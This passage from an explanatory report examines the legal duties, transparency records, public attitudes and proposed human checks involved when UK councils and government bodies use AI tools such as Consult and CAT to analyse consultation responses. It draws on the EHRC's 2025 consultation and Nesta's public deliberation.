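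No known ruling from 2025 or 2026 decides whether officials can meet these duties by relying on an AI's analysis of responses. The closest case, from New Zealand, concerns criminal records. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that errors were beyond judicial review because an automated system had made them. The ministry remained responsible for the system's accuracy.

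British law also requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when an official relies heavily on AI, those steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. On this view, a council that had never tested its software would be easier to challenge than one whose software had been audited. But courts let authorities decide how much to inquire, and intervene only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it knew enough. Huq also notes that the UK's new rights to contest automated decisions, in force since February 2026, don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. Those rights probably wouldn't cover a vote by councillors who had read an AI summary.

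Official documents don't settle the question either. The UK government publishes transparency records that describe how its AI tools work, how their developers tested them and what risks they carry. In the May 2025 record for Consult, DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while making sure that officials read and consider every response, which it was still working on with government lawyers. The tool has no appeals process of its own because it makes no decisions, so anyone who objects has to go to the department that ran the consultation. A transparency record also describes a tool in general, so it can't show residents what happened to their own replies.

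A dispute over a 2025 consultation could have tested the law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, received more than 50,000 responses about guidance that affects trans people's access to single-sex spaces. Good Law Project's *The EHRC is ignoring trans voices* (2025) published a leaked message acknowledging that the regulator's approach might miss insightful points made by only one or a few people, and that nobody could act on 50,000 separate points. Good Law Project, which campaigned against the guidance, said the regulator planned not to read half of the responses. According to Wareham's *EHRC confirms AI used for consultation about segregating Trans+ people*, the regulator confirmed only "supervised use of AI" alongside expert legal assessment.

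If staff read a random half of the responses, they would have a 50 per cent chance of missing a point that one person made, but only a 3 per cent chance of missing one that five people made. AI might find the points staff miss, and staff could test how often it does by planting known views among the responses. Parallel Parliament's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2025) records that a minister, asked in Parliament about the EHRC's use of AI, replied that the analysis was a matter for the EHRC. Good Law Project later decided not to pursue legal action over the public's right to know about the consultation, and concentrated on challenging the guidance itself.

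### What the public asked for

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked 144 people about Consult in May and June 2025 and reported the results in *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* The participants met in 18 small groups for about three and a half hours, watched videos about the tool and discussed its risks and benefits. By the end, 60 per cent felt positive about its use and 18 per cent felt negative, but fewer accepted the risks, with 42 per cent accepting them and 34 per cent not.

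When Nesta asked participants to choose up to three safeguards, 85 per cent chose human oversight. More than half chose clear records, and more than half chose guidelines on using AI. Participants wanted staff to check a larger share of responses for more important decisions and for sensitive or local subjects. More than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing what the developers planned to do about it.

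Some participants wanted to know whenever a public body used AI, while others feared that announcing it would put people off responding. Nesta recommends telling people in simple language when AI is used, then monitoring how many people respond and how diverse the respondents are.

These people knew more about the tool than most residents would, and its developers had reviewed the videos for accuracy and balance. Other people may view such tools less favourably. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 survey in which only 30 per cent of people said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

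The department asks staff to review CAT's list of themes but makes it optional to check which themes CAT assigns to each response, arguing that staff time is better spent on the list. That priority is sensible but falls short of what Nesta's participants wanted. Having people code a sample of 400 responses, without seeing CAT's assignments, would add a human check on the counts while sparing staff from reading every response.

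Some participants also wanted guidelines to be mandatory, with consequences for breaking them. A council can bind itself by publishing its rules before the first interview. It might promise that officers will correct the report and delay the vote if the report's figure for any main theme differs from the blind-coded sample by more than five points. In the high-street consultation, the eight-point error on disabled parking would have triggered that rule.
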